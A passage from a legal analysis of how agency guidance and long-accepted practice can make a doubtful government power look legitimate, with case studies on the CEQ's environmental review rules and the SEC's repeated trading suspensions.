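The safeguards took time to write, and the Interior Department published its version in October 2020, a year after the order. Less than three months later, President Biden revoked the order on his first day in office, in the White House's *Revocation of Certain Executive Orders Concerning Federal Regulation* (2021). According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agencies are Rescinding Guidance Regulations at a Rapid Pace*, 31 agencies had adopted such rules by then, and 16 of those agencies had dropped them by July 2021. The rules hardly lasted long enough for anyone to learn whether petitions and comments made guidance less binding.

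The second Trump administration restored some of this policy. In the Department of Justice's *Reinstating the Prohibition on Improper Guidance Documents* (2025), Attorney General Pam Bondi withdrew the department's 2021 policy on guidance and asked for a report on how to eliminate improper uses of guidance. According to Burba and Mathur's *DOJ’s Shifting View of Guidance Documents* (2025), this revived the substance of two memos from Trump's first term. But Bondi's memo is addressed only to Justice Department employees, so it doesn't replace the order that Biden revoked. In May 2026 the Pacific Legal Foundation was still blaming that revocation for agencies' behaviour.

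Bondi also found guidance useful. In July 2025 she published her department's view of how discrimination law applies to diversity programmes, with a list of "best practices". *US Attorney General Issues Guidance on Federal Antidiscrimination Laws*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes these practices as non-binding, but a university that depends on federal grants would be taking a risk if it ignored the guidance.

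### Effect or intent

The most influential academic critic of guidance is Robert Anthony, who complained in 1992 that agencies often issue it with the "intent or effect" of binding the public. Most of his argument concerned intent. When ACUS turned his work into advice that year, it dropped the word "effect" and advised agencies only against issuing guidance they intended to be binding. Courts often ask about intent too, but in practice they look mainly at whether a document uses words like "shall" or "may". Agency lawyers have learned to write "may". Parrillo found just one appeals-court decision, from 2015, that clearly struck down guidance solely because officials applied it rigidly.

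An agency's intent is sometimes easy to see. In the 1990s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration offered employers fewer inspections if they met conditions it had no authority to impose. A court ruled in 1999 that the offer left employers with no real choice. The pressure came from the agency's own offer, so defenders of guidance can't blame it on the way Congress designed the scheme.

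In most cases, though, critics have a stronger argument if they focus on the effect of guidance rather than its intent. A company that can't risk ignoring a document is bound by it, whatever the agency intended. Parrillo replies that if this made guidance illegitimate, most agencies could hardly issue any, including the guidance that companies ask for. That is a good argument against a ban, but a less convincing one against requiring more consultation on the documents that companies are least able to ignore. The FDA already publishes drafts for comment. Companies seeking approval for a product almost always follow the draft immediately, but they at least get a chance to change the final version.

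Much of this disagreement depends on facts that agencies could record, though some of it is about values and no study will resolve that part. To judge why officials chose guidance over a rule, researchers would need the internal papers on that decision. To judge the guidance's effect, they would need to know how many companies asked to depart from it, how long they waited, what they spent and what reasons the agency gave. If companies with sound alternatives regularly got permission in time to use them, the guidance would be working as advice. If there were hardly any requests, researchers would have to ask companies whether they were content with the guidance or had decided that asking wasn't worth the trouble.

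## The case that long-accepted practice makes a power legitimate

Silence from Congress is as hard to interpret as silence from companies. Congress has sometimes done nothing for decades while officials used a doubtful power, and some judges treat this acquiescence as evidence that the power is lawful. On this view, an agency can have authority that no statute clearly gave it, because Congress consented by letting the practice continue.

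### Oil land in Wyoming

In 1897 Congress opened public land containing oil to any citizen who wanted to explore it and buy it for a nominal price. By 1909 drillers in California were claiming land so quickly that the director of the Geological Survey expected the government to have none left within months and then have to buy back oil that the navy needed. President Taft withdrew the public land within an area of about three million acres in California and Wyoming, to give Congress time to pass a better law. No statute explicitly authorized this, and he later told Congress that his authority was unclear. Six months after the withdrawal, prospectors drilled on some of the land in Wyoming, found oil and transferred their claim to a group that included the Midwest Oil Company. The government sued to recover the land and the value of 50,000 barrels of oil.

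The government won *United States v. Midwest Oil Co* (1915) in the Supreme Court. The majority relied on past practice and declined to say whether Taft would have had the power without it. Over 80 years, presidents had issued at least 252 orders setting land aside without a statute authorising them: 99 for Indian reservations, 109 for military uses and 44 for bird reserves. When the Senate asked in 1902 what authority the Land Office had for withdrawing land, the office listed about a hundred orders and claimed a long-recognised power. Congress did nothing, and Justice Lamar wrote that its "silence was acquiescence."

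Lamar accepted that the executive can't create a power just by using it, but he thought a long-standing practice that Congress knew about raised a presumption that Congress had agreed to it. People arrange their affairs around what officials do and assume somebody would have stopped an unlawful practice before it became routine.

Two facts made this presumption easier to accept. The government owned the land, so Congress was like a landowner who had let a manager keep some fields off the market for years. And prospectors had no right to public land until they staked a valid claim, so the order took nothing from them. Neither fact holds when an agency imposes a new duty on a private company. Sixty-one years after the decision, Congress took back the implied power in a 1976 land-management act that named *Midwest Oil*.

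### Practice in later cases

In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, and Justice Frankfurter wrote a concurrence that lawyers still use as a test of past practice. He said that a practice could become a "gloss" on the president's constitutional power if it was systematic and unbroken, if Congress had long known of it, and if nobody had questioned it before. Truman's seizure easily failed this test because Frankfurter found only three comparable seizures, all within a six-month period in 1941.

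The Supreme Court was more generous to the president in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). To free American hostages in Iran, the United States had agreed to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to an international tribunal. An engineering firm with its own claim objected. The Court found that no statute specifically authorised the president to suspend such claims, but it upheld the suspension anyway. Presidents had been settling Americans' claims against foreign governments for nearly two centuries, and Congress had passed laws to help carry out the settlements, which is better evidence of consent than silence. The justices stressed that their ruling was narrow and said that decisions in this area had little value as precedent.

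For agencies, the more relevant idea is re-enactment. If Congress passes a law again without changing words that an agency has already interpreted, it may have approved the interpretation. The Supreme Court used this reasoning in *National Lead* (1920), a dispute about refunds of import duty. A company that pressed imported linseed for oil and exported the leftover oil-cake could reclaim the oil-cake's share of the duty. Oil-cake weighs more than the oil but is worth less, so dividing the duty by weight would have produced a bigger refund. The Court accepted a division by value, counting in its favor the government's long-standing interpretation and Congress's repeated re-enactment of the law.

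*Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983) applied a similar argument to guidance. In 1970 the Internal Revenue Service announced that private schools that discriminated by race could no longer count as charities for tax purposes, and it explained why in a published ruling the next year. The statute didn't mention race. The Supreme Court agreed with the agency's interpretation, partly because of what Congress had done since. Members had introduced 13 bills to overturn the policy, but none got out of committee. In 1976 Congress also denied tax exemptions to social clubs that discriminated, and the committee reports referred to the rule for schools. The Court acknowledged that congressional inaction is usually a poor guide, but thought this case was exceptional because Congress had paid the issue so much attention.

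### Knowledge, a chance to object, and reliance

These cases depend on three premises: that the legislature knew about the practice, that it had a real opportunity to stop the practice, and that people relied on it. If all three hold, a court that ends the practice will disrupt settled arrangements that the legislature could have changed itself.

Meeting the knowledge requirement takes an actual practice as well as a document. In *United States v. Erie R. Co* (1915), decided the same day as *Midwest Oil*, the Supreme Court refused to give a ruling by the federal railway regulator the usual weight because the regulator had never enforced it and the railways had uniformly done the opposite. Guidance that agencies never sent to Congress, such as the 2013 document on leveraged loans, would also have trouble meeting the requirement.

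Reliance is most convincing when the regulated company has also accepted the practice. In *United States Shipping Board Emergency Fleet Corporation v. Western Union Telegraph Co* (1927), the Supreme Court considered whether a government shipping company could send telegrams at the lower government rate. It looked to how the government and Western Union had applied the relevant act for more than 55 years. The bodies that test frontier AI are too new to have a comparable history.

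### Why silence may prove little

Congress can fail to act for many reasons. A committee chair may refuse to schedule a bill, or members may dislike an agency's policy but disagree about what should replace it. Some members may like the policy and not care whether the agency had the power to adopt it, and others may never have heard of it.

The president's veto makes Congress's silence even harder to interpret. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a Supreme Court case about tariffs, Justice Gorsuch wrote that once a court reads a doubtful statute as giving the president a power, Congress may find it almost impossible to get the power back, because any president will want to veto the attempt. Justice Kavanaugh replied in dissent that Congress can withhold money, hold up appointments and pressure the president in other ways. It has, for example, barred the government from spending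 money to bring Guantanamo detainees to the United States. These tools probably work well enough when a policy is prominent, but they seem much less useful against a technical definition in a staff manual.

Justice Scalia made the best-known objection to relying on past practice. The Constitution lets the president fill vacant posts temporarily while the Senate is in recess. In January 2012, President Obama used this power to appoint three members of the National Labor Relations Board during a three-day break. When the board ruled against Noel Canning, a Pepsi-Cola bottler, the company argued that the appointments were invalid.

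All nine justices agreed with the company, but they disagreed about why. According to SCOTUSblog's *National Labor Relations Board v. Noel Canning*, the Court held that presidents may fill any existing vacancy during any recess of sufficient length, including one in the middle of a session. The majority relied heavily on past practice to support that broad power, but found the three-day recess in this case too short. Scalia and three other justices thought the Constitution's text ruled out appointments during breaks within a session and appointments to posts that had fallen vacant before the recess. Scalia's opinion for the four accused the majority of an "adverse-possession theory" of executive power.

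In property law, adverse possession lets a squatter who openly occupies land for long enough become its owner if the real owner doesn't act. Blackman (2014), in *has the president acquired the recess appointment through adverse possession*, went through the usual requirements and noted that Obama had certainly acted openly, since he held a press conference. Scalia complained that the contest is unequal because a president can act alone, but the majority expected the Senate to object "as a body", so protests by individual senators wouldn't be enough. Blackman (2014), in *Noel Canning, Federalism, and Constitutional Structure*, quotes Scalia's prediction that people would cite the decision in contexts "presently unimagined".

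*Congress on Recess* (2014) suggests that relying on practice is more like following precedent than like adverse possession. Courts had not interpreted the recess clause for over 200 years, so the other branches had to work out its meaning. This is a fair point about the clause, but a precedent normally comes from a judge who has heard both sides, while an executive practice often comes from the officials who benefit from it.

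Even a very old practice can't override a clear statute. In a land case from the early 1920s, reproduced on FindLaw, the Supreme Court held that a change in the Land Department's practice could not alter the meaning of an act of Congress. The Court also rejected long-standing agency practices in 1978, when it ruled against the Securities and Exchange Commission's repeated trading suspensions, and in 2021, when it ruled against the Federal Trade Commission's court claims for refunds.

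### When nobody has used the power before

If long practice is evidence of a power, long disuse may suggest that the power doesn't exist. A 1977 emergency-powers act lets the president "regulate" imports to deal with a foreign threat. In 2025 President Trump used it to impose tariffs of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners, and separate tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the act did not authorise any tariffs, partly because it had long gone unused for that purpose.

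The six justices relied mainly on the act's text, which doesn't mention tariffs or duties. But they also noted that no president had ever found this power in the act, and called that "strong evidence" against it. Justice Kagan counted eight presidents between 1977 and 2024 who had used the act for other things and turned to other statutes for tariffs. Three of the six, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, also concluded from the novelty of the claimed power and the enormous scale of the tariffs that the president needed clear authorisation under the major questions doctrine.

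Kavanaugh argued that the power wasn't new. President Nixon imposed a 10% tariff in 1971, and his lawyers defended it in court under an older act that used the same words about regulating imports. A specialised appeals court upheld the tariff in 1975. Two years later Congress put the same words into the new act, so Kavanaugh thought Congress must have accepted that they covered tariffs.

The majority rejected this re-enactment argument. In its view, Congress adopts an earlier interpretation only if the meaning was already "well-settled", and one limited decision by a specialised court did not settle it. The majority also pointed to the House committee report that Kavanaugh had used to show that Congress knew about Nixon's tariff. In that report, the committee complained that presidents had turned the old act into something its authors never envisioned, so Congress can evidently know about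 an interpretation and keep the words without approving of it.

Kavanaugh also objected that an emergency power shouldn't disappear because nobody has needed it. This seems right for a power meant for rare events, since it will rarely have been used. It is less convincing for this act, which presidents had invoked more than 70 times by Kavanaugh's own count. His better example was a 2022 decision that let the government require vaccination for millions of healthcare workers, although it had not traditionally done so. Novelty therefore counts against a claimed power but doesn't always defeat it.

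The argument from novelty discourages agencies from suddenly finding a large power in an old statute, but it has the awkward side effect of rewarding them for using a doubtful power early and modestly, so that they have a record to point to later. An agency that wants to apply an old statute to frontier models has no such record because the models are new.

### Holdings and passing remarks

Judges' past statements can also make a power look more settled than it is. A holding is a court's ruling on a question it had to answer to decide the case, and lower courts must follow it. Anything else the judge says about the law is a dictum (plural dicta), which may be persuasive but isn't binding. The parties argue about the questions that decide their case, so a dictum may have gone unchallenged.

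In the tariff decision, for example, Kavanaugh wrote that the majority accepted that presidents could use the act to impose import quotas or ban imports outright. But the majority said it was ruling only on tariffs, and that any statement about the limits of the president's other powers over imports would be "plain dicta". A future president could quote the case in support of quotas, but the Court did not decide whether quotas were lawful.

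Lawyers often disagree about which statements in a ruling are holding and which are dicta, and even dicta can carry weight when they come from the Supreme Court. In *Separating Holding from Dicta*, McCarthy (2025) argues that a 2024 ruling against the White House's environmental review rules was dicta, and faults the judges for ignoring Supreme Court dicta that supported the rules.

One such remark can eventually make a power seem settled. Suppose a statute lets a harbour agency "inspect" ships. In 1985 a shipowner is fined for refusing to let inspectors aboard and challenges the fine. The judge upholds it and adds that the agency may, of course, keep a ship in port until it finishes an inspection. The agency had not detained this ship, and neither side had mentioned detention.

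In 1992 another owner sues, arguing only that nine days was too long for the agency to hold a ship. The court therefore cites the 1985 judgment for the power to detain and discusses only how long the detention lasted. The agency then cites both judgments in its staff manual. In 2004 a third judge cites the judgments and the manual, and calls the power long established. In 2010 the legislature renews the statute without changing the word "inspect", and the agency's lawyers say that the legislature has thereby approved detention.

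The agency can now cite three judgments, a manual and a re-enactment, but nobody has ever argued about whether a power to inspect includes a power to detain. Even so, shipping lines and insurers may have relied on the practice in their planning for years. A court would need to know whether legislators had heard of the detentions, and whether an owner could afford to challenge one while the ship sat in port losing money, before treating this history as acquiescence.

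## The Council on Environmental Quality and its environmental review rules, 1970 to 2026

The Council on Environmental Quality, part of the Executive Office of the President, has a history much like the imaginary harbour agency's. For more than forty years, courts and most federal agencies treated its rules on environmental reviews as law, although no statute expressly authorized the council to issue binding rules. Presidents of both parties kept the rules, Congress referred to them in more than thirty statutes, and the Supreme Court cited them with approval. This history made the rules an especially strong candidate for the argument that long acceptance can make up for a missing statute.

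### From guidelines to regulations

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) became law on 1 January 1970. Before a federal agency takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, it must write a "detailed statement" of the likely effects and the alternatives. The agency can still choose a harmful project once it has considered the harm. Congress created the Council in the same act to advise the president, review how agencies were complying and recommend policies. Congress left agencies to design their own review procedures but required them to consult the Council when they did so.

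In March 1970 President Nixon ordered the Council to issue guidelines on writing the statements. The Council issued them that year and revised them in 1971 and 1973. The judge in *Iowa v. Council on Environmental Quality*, a 2025 case about the Council's powers, cited appeals court rulings from that period. One court wrote in 1971 that the Council's function was "in no way regulatory", and two others, in 1972 and 1973, called the guidelines "merely advisory".

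The Council regarded the guidelines as mandatory, and in 1975 the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, agreed. It rejected a multivolume environmental statement because the Interior Department hadn't followed the guidelines. The government took the case to the Supreme Court, where its lawyer, the Solicitor General, conceded in a footnote that the guidelines "do not bind agencies of the Executive branch". The Supreme Court ruled for the government in 1976 without mentioning the Council. In *Marin Audubon Society v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2024), the D.C. Circuit described the footnote as a "quasi-confession of error".

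In May 1977 President Carter amended Nixon's order so that the Council would issue "regulations" instead of guidelines, and told agencies to comply unless a statute prevented it. He cited NEPA, other environmental laws and his authority as president. The Council issued 92 regulations in November 1978, which replaced about seventy separate sets of agency rules. The regulations required an agency to write a full environmental impact statement for any action with significant effects. If it didn't expect significant effects, it wrote a shorter environmental assessment to explain why. For kinds of action that normally did little harm, it could claim a "categorical exclusion", a term the Council coined, and write neither document.

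The Council took public comment on these rules, so the only serious objection was that Congress had never given it the power to make them. Several commenters raised this objection in 1978, and the Council answered that the president had the necessary authority under the Constitution and NEPA.

### Four mentions in the Supreme Court

The first Supreme Court case to involve the new rules was *Andrus v. Sierra Club* (1979). Three organisations wanted the Fish and Wildlife Service to write an impact statement on proposed budget cuts that would affect more than 30 million acres. The Council's new rules didn't require one for a budget request. The Court gave those rules "substantial deference", even though the Council's earlier guidelines had taken the opposite view, and ruled against the organisations. The justices noted that Carter had turned advisory guidelines into mandatory regulations, but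 they didn't consider whether he had the authority to do so.

That omission is odd, because the Court had discussed a very similar question the same year in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown*. Chrysler was trying to stop the government from releasing information the company had submitted under rules based on executive orders. The Court held that a regulation has the force of law only if it can be traced to a grant of lawmaking power from Congress, and it found no such grant for the disclosure rules.

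The Supreme Court mentioned the source of the Council's power in two more cases in 1989. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, it merely reported that Carter had told the Council to issue regulations and that the Council had done so. In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council*, it repeated that the rules deserved substantial deference and added that they "impose a duty on all federal agencies", citing the rules themselves as its authority.

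The most helpful sentence for the Council came in *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), where the Supreme Court described it as "established by NEPA with authority to issue regulations interpreting it". The Court included the sentence as background to a different dispute and gave no reasons for it, although a quick reading could suggest that Congress had settled the question of the Council's authority in 1970.

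Lower courts and reference books then relied on such remarks. In a 1990 footnote, the appeals court for several Midwestern states called the rules binding and cited a law journal article that had cited NEPA, Carter's order, *Andrus* and one other case. A standard legal encyclopedia cited a 2017 trial court decision, which had cited *Public Citizen*. The judge in *Iowa* traced these citations and found no binding decision that clearly analysed the Council's authority.

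In several cases between 1999 and 2006, the D.C. Circuit expressed doubt that the Council had any power to regulate, but each time it left the question undecided because neither party had raised it. Colburn (2015), in *Administering the National Environmental Policy Act*, traced the Council's authority mainly to the president's constitutional powers and found little basis for it in NEPA. He also pointed out that a court has to decide whether an agency can make binding law only when the outcome of a case depends on the answer.

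Few environmental cases challenged the validity of the Council's rules, because neither side would have gained much by doing so. A group suing over a new road, for example, wanted to show that the agency had broken the rules, and the agency wanted to show it had complied.

In 1989 the Council's chairman, Alan Hill, asked a Senate subcommittee for statutory authority, because the regulations rested solely on an executive order and such orders were "always subject to challenge". The chairman of the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, made the same request, but Congress never granted it.

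### Flights over San Francisco

The Federal Aviation Administration and the National Park Service jointly regulate tourist flights over national parks. In January 2023 they approved a plan for four parks around San Francisco that allowed 2,548 flights a year, the average number companies had been flying, with new limits on aircraft, routes and schedules. Because the plan would slightly improve existing conditions, the agencies claimed a categorical exclusion. The Marin Audubon Society and others sued, arguing that the agencies couldn't use the existing flights as a baseline.

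All three judges agreed with the challengers in November 2024. The agencies had admitted that they had never studied the existing flights under NEPA, so comparing the plan with those flights proved very little. That was enough to decide the case, but two of the judges also declared the Council's regulations ultra vires, meaning beyond its legal authority. Neither side had asked them to do this, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2024) noted that both had kept their arguments within the Council's rules.

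Judge Randolph wrote this part of the opinion, as he had written the 2000 decision against the EPA's monitoring guidance. He started from the principle in *Chrysler* that binding rules need a delegation from Congress, and found none in NEPA, where the Council's job is to appraise and recommend. He also found none in the other laws that Carter had cited. Under one, the EPA refers objectionable projects to the Council, and under another, the Council's chairman assists agencies and can make regulations only about a fund for studies and projects.

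Randolph also compared the Council with the Council of Economic Advisers, another White House body to which Congress gave practically identical duties. No president had expanded that body's powers by executive order, and it had remained purely advisory. This suggests that the difference between the two came from Carter's order and not from anything Congress wrote.

He then addressed the Supreme Court's remarks. He accepted that a lower court must follow the Supreme Court's "carefully considered language", even when it is dicta, but thought it need not follow every stray remark on a question that nobody had argued. He thought the deference in *Andrus* couldn't survive the end of *Chevron*, and in any case the justices in *Andrus* hadn't examined whether the Council could make enforceable rules.

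### Could the president simply tell agencies what to do?

The best defence of Carter's order is probably that a president may instruct the people who work for him. The Constitution makes the president responsible for seeing that the laws are faithfully executed. The Council addressed its rules to federal agencies, not private companies, so Carter could say he was only making his own officials follow a common procedure. This is close to Colburn's explanation of why the rules worked.

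Randolph replied that the rules went well beyond the internal management of the executive branch. An internal management order creates no rights for outsiders, and courts don't review whether officials obey it. But private groups regularly sued to enforce the Council's rules, and courts set aside projects that violated them. The rules also displaced procedures that Congress had told agencies to develop themselves, and they covered independent bodies such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

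This reply is more convincing about lawsuits than about the president's instructions to agencies. A president could presumably tell the Park Service to follow a common checklist and dismiss an official who refused. It is much harder to see how the president alone could give a conservation group the right to enforce that checklist in court. For decades, the Council's rules both instructed agencies and gave outside groups something to enforce, and because nobody challenged the rules' authority, courts didn't have to separate the two.

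### Srinivasan's objection

Chief Judge Srinivasan agreed with his colleagues about the flights but not about the Council. Courts normally decide only the questions the parties bring to them, partly because judges make better decisions after hearing both sides. For that reason, the D.C. Circuit had already declined several times to decide this exact question. The regulation in the case also didn't bind anyone, since it let agencies use an exclusion but didn't require them to. Randolph answered that parties can't cure a breach of the separation of powers by agreeing to ignore it.

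Srinivasan also objected to the remedy. The majority cancelled the flight plan, although the challengers and the government both wanted to keep it while the agencies redid their analysis. Without the plan, the groups that won the case would have been worse off, because flights would have continued under the older interim permissions, which had none of the new protections for wildlife and visitors.

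Under ordinary judicial practice, Srinivasan seems right, because the majority's ruling on the Council wasn't needed and neither side had briefed it. But his approach doesn't solve the problem that bothered Randolph, which is that an agency can go on using a doubtful power indefinitely if judges wait for someone to question it and the people in court have no reason to.

Twenty Republican-led states sued the Council in May 2024 over its latest revision of the rules. They argued that the Council had gone too far, but did not dispute its power to make binding rules, according to Martin and Perls (2024), in *The D.C. Circuit Undermines CEQ's Regulatory Authority Under NEPA*. The states wanted the court to restore the version that the first Trump administration had issued in 2020, and an argument that the Council had no power to regulate would have threatened that version too.

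*D.C. Circuit Upends CEQ's NEPA Rules*, published on the law blog Notice & Comment the day *Marin Audubon* was decided, treated the ruling on the Council as a holding that upset almost five decades of practice. Both sides then asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case and remove that part of the opinion. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the government argued that this part undermined Congress's aim of a unified review process.

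The D.C. Circuit refused to rehear the case on 31 January 2025, and no judge asked for a vote. In a statement attached to the order, *Marin Audubon Society v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2025), Srinivasan wrote for himself and six colleagues, a majority of the court's active judges. They saw no need for a rehearing because the ruling on the Council was unnecessary to the result. In their view, then, it was a dictum, like the Supreme Court remarks that Randolph had declined to follow.

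### Whether Congress had accepted the rules

After *Marin Audubon*, Daniel Traynor, the North Dakota judge hearing the states' lawsuit, asked for extra briefs on the Council's authority, and this time the parties argued the point properly. The Council and its supporters relied on the Supreme Court's remarks, the president's power to delegate his duties, and decades of acceptance by Congress. Traynor rejected all three arguments on 3 February 2025. "For forty years CEQ's authority has been assumed", he wrote, but he did not treat that assumption as a precedent.

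Traynor distinguished *Midwest Oil*, the 1915 oil-land case on congressional acquiescence, because it concerned the government's own property and nobody's existing rights. Most other examples of acquiescence came from areas such as foreign affairs and national security, where presidents have powers of their own. Traynor thought the Council's rules were different because they affected outsiders and raised a constitutional question about who makes law. He thought Congress had to answer that question explicitly.

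Traynor struck down only the Council's 2024 rule, although his reasoning should also have applied to the 2020 version, which the Council had issued under the same order from Carter. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, he indicated that the 2020 version was back in force.

Traynor's ruling didn't last either. By July 2025 the Council had removed its rules, so the appeals court dismissed the case as moot and vacated the ruling. Courts often vacate a ruling when the appeal becomes moot, so that the losing side isn't bound by a decision it can no longer challenge. Later courts may still find Traynor's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

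The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Council could issue binding rules. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, outside groups raised the Council's authority in their briefs, though the parties hadn't. The Court didn't address it and instead told judges to give "substantial deference" to each agency's reasonable decisions about its own environmental reviews.

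Defenders of the rules think Congress had effectively settled the question of the Council's authority to issue them. Martin and Perls, of Harvard's environmental law programme, accept that NEPA doesn't expressly let the Council regulate, but point out that presidents, courts and Congress had affirmed the arrangement over about fifty years. When Congress amended NEPA in 2023, it left the Council's role unchanged and wrote into the statute a 2020 Council provision letting one agency use another's categorical exclusions. The rules also helped companies whose projects needed permits from several agencies, because they could expect each agency to follow the same basic procedure.

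Other laws were also available to cite. A 2015 transport law used the Council's definition of an environmental assessment, and a 2016 water law relied on its rules for certain reviews by the Army Corps of Engineers. Congress had even incorporated five of the Council's regulations into the air-tour law at issue in *Marin Audubon*, though not the one on categorical exclusions.

The Council, by then under new leadership, rejected this argument in its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). It reasoned that Congress can borrow a definition from a regulation without giving the regulation's author any power. It added that Congress knew how to grant the power to issue regulations, because it had expressly done so in 1984 for running the research fund, and that Congress had left the 1989 requests for broader authority unanswered.

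This dispute is a better test of acquiescence than most, because the usual doubts about acquiescence hardly apply. Congress plainly knew about the rules and had many opportunities to object, but it referred to them in statutes instead. Agencies and developers had also relied on the rules for decades. Exactly what Congress had accepted remains unclear. It may have thought that the Council had a lasting power of its own, or only that presidents could tell the Council to write rules for as long as they wanted them.

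The Council came close to conceding the second possibility when it wrote that "at most, Congress acquiesced to the President's authority" to direct the Council to issue regulations. If so, decades of practice could have made the rules lawful while Carter's order stood, but couldn't protect them from a president who revoked it.

The usurpation view fits the case only in part. Carter gave the Council a power that Congress hadn't, a year after the government had told the Supreme Court that the Council's guidelines weren't binding. But he did it in a published order, and the rules mainly restrained the government itself. The case isn't quite ordinary administration either, because an agency that publishes its reading of a vague statute is usually doing a job that Congress gave it, and Congress had given most of this job to other agencies. The rules were useful and widely accepted, but they still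 depended on the president's continued support.

### The repeal and the return to guidance

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Carter's order and gave the Council 30 days to propose repealing its regulations. Eleven days later, the D.C. Circuit turned down the government's request to rehear *Marin Audubon*. On 25 February, the Council published an interim rule removing the regulations, which took effect on 11 April.

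The Council received about 108,000 comments on the interim rule. Around 90,000 were form letters, and the Council counted 457 as unique. It changed nothing in response and made the repeal final on 8 January 2026. The Council reasoned that without Carter's order it had no authority to keep the regulations and so had to repeal them. It declined to say whether Carter had the authority to issue the order. A future president could therefore try to reissue it, though opponents could cite the D.C. Circuit's opinion against it.

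The Council still tells agencies how to conduct environmental reviews, but it now does so through guidance. In February 2025 it gave them a year to revise their procedures. Under its *Agency NEPA Implementation Guidance*, agencies are "encouraged to follow" a template the Council supplied. The Harvard programme found that the procedures several agencies announced that summer reflected the Council's draft template. That isn't surprising, since presidential appointees run most of these agencies and the president had ordered the revisions.

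In April 2026 the Council replaced its 2010 advice on categorical exclusions, announcing the change in *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act Guidance* (2026). The older advice had emphasised inviting public comment before an agency created or changed an exclusion. According to the Harvard programme, agencies don't have to invite comment under the new advice.

On 29 June 2026 the Council withdrew 18 guidance memos issued between 1976 and 2024. It said many were obsolete or out of line with current law or the administration's policy. It may update and reissue some of them, according to the Department of Energy's *Notification of Withdrawal of Certain CEQ Guidance Documents* (2026).

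Several agencies have made a similar change to their own procedures. In July 2025 the Interior Department, which oversees much of the country's public land, removed most of its binding regulations on review procedures and put the procedures in a handbook, with appendices listing which actions normally need a review and which are excluded. It can revise the handbook without notice and comment. People who live near a proposed mine can still sue if the department approves it without the review that NEPA requires, but they will probably find it harder to argue that the department broke its own binding rules.

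## How long untested powers last and who challenges them

The Council on Environmental Quality's binding rules lasted 46 years before a president removed them. Courts sometimes strike down a doubtful power, and Congress occasionally grants the authority an agency lacked, but either can take decades.

### Ten days at a time

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices American stock markets. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let it suspend trading in a stock without notice or a hearing "for a period not exceeding ten days" if it thought the public interest and the protection of investors required it. From 1944 the SEC applied the ten-day limit to each order, so it could extend a suspension by issuing another order when one ran out. One suspension lasted 13 years, as Justice Brennan pointed out in the U.S. Supreme Court case *SEC v. Sloan* (1978).

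Samuel Sloan, a small stockbroker, ended this practice. The New Republic describes him as a college dropout, chess enthusiast and former New York taxi driver. He had bet that shares in Canadian Javelin would fall. In November 1973 the SEC suspended trading in the shares over allegedly false press releases, and it kept renewing the order until January 1975. Three months later it suspended trading again because Canadian police were investigating possible manipulation of the price. This time it issued 37 consecutive orders, covering just over a year. The SEC had revoked Sloan's broker registration the day before this second series began. He owned 13 shares and acted as his own lawyer.

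The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, dismissed most of Sloan's first complaint as frivolous. But in *Sloan v. Securities & Exchange Commission* (1975), the judges noted that the question of renewals had apparently "never been judicially considered", although the SEC had been renewing suspensions for 31 years. The SEC offered Sloan a hearing, so the court dismissed his case to let him have one first. The SEC then rejected his first request as improperly drawn up and refused the second in April 1976. He sued again two days later. In *Sloan v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1976), the judges ruled for him and ordered the SEC to stop the renewals.

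The Supreme Court agreed in May 1978. All nine justices ruled against the SEC, and five of them joined Justice Rehnquist's opinion. He read the ten days as the maximum for any single set of circumstances. Elsewhere in the act, Congress required notice and a chance of a hearing before the SEC could impose a longer suspension, so he found it hard to believe that Congress had allowed an endless one without either. According to the Court's transcript, a justice asked the SEC's lawyer, Harvey Pitt, whether there was any limit to the number of consecutive orders. Pitt replied that courts could check whether the SEC had abused its discretion. That would have been difficult, because the SEC's public notices almost always repeated the statute. When the SEC finally considered giving Sloan a hearing, it wanted him to state under oath why its undisclosed reasons were wrong, which Justice Brennan called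 "obscurantism run riot".

The SEC also argued, with some good evidence, that Congress had acquiesced. It had told a House subcommittee about the renewals in 1963, a Senate committee had written that it "accepts this interpretation", and Congress had then re-enacted the power. But the SEC's disclosure was one paragraph in a 30-page report, and Congress was mainly considering whether to extend the power to shares traded outside the exchanges. The majority refused to presume from "a few isolated statements" that Congress as a whole knew about the practice. Justice Blackmun gave the Senate committee's approval more weight and would have allowed some renewals in an emergency, though not a year of them without reasons.

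The orders also expired too quickly for a court to review them. The last one had expired in May 1976, so the SEC suggested that there might be nothing left to decide. The justices decided the case anyway because Sloan could easily face such orders again. Without this exception for short-lived orders that could recur, an agency could avoid review indefinitely by keeping its orders brief.

Congress left the ruling in place. Twelve years later, the *Market Reform Act of 1990* rewrote the clause, changing the limit to ten business days but adding no power to renew a suspension of a single stock. The act also let the SEC issue emergency orders during major market disturbances, but capped them at ten business days "including extensions".

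Even one suspension can do lasting damage. In July 2026 Senator Rick Scott and Representative John Moolenaar asked the SEC to suspend trading in Chinese companies for ten business days whenever the government adds them to certain national-security lists. Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *Could the SEC Suspend Alibaba, Baidu, NIO and Other Chinese Military-Linked Stocks?* (2026) warns that a suspension is often the "kiss of death" for a stock that trades outside the main exchanges, because brokers can't simply resume quoting it. The 1978 *Sloan* decision would stop the SEC from repeating such an order on the same facts, but the ten days could still run out before anyone ruled on the company's objection. The decision therefore narrowed the power without making it much easier to challenge.

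### Refunds under an injunction clause

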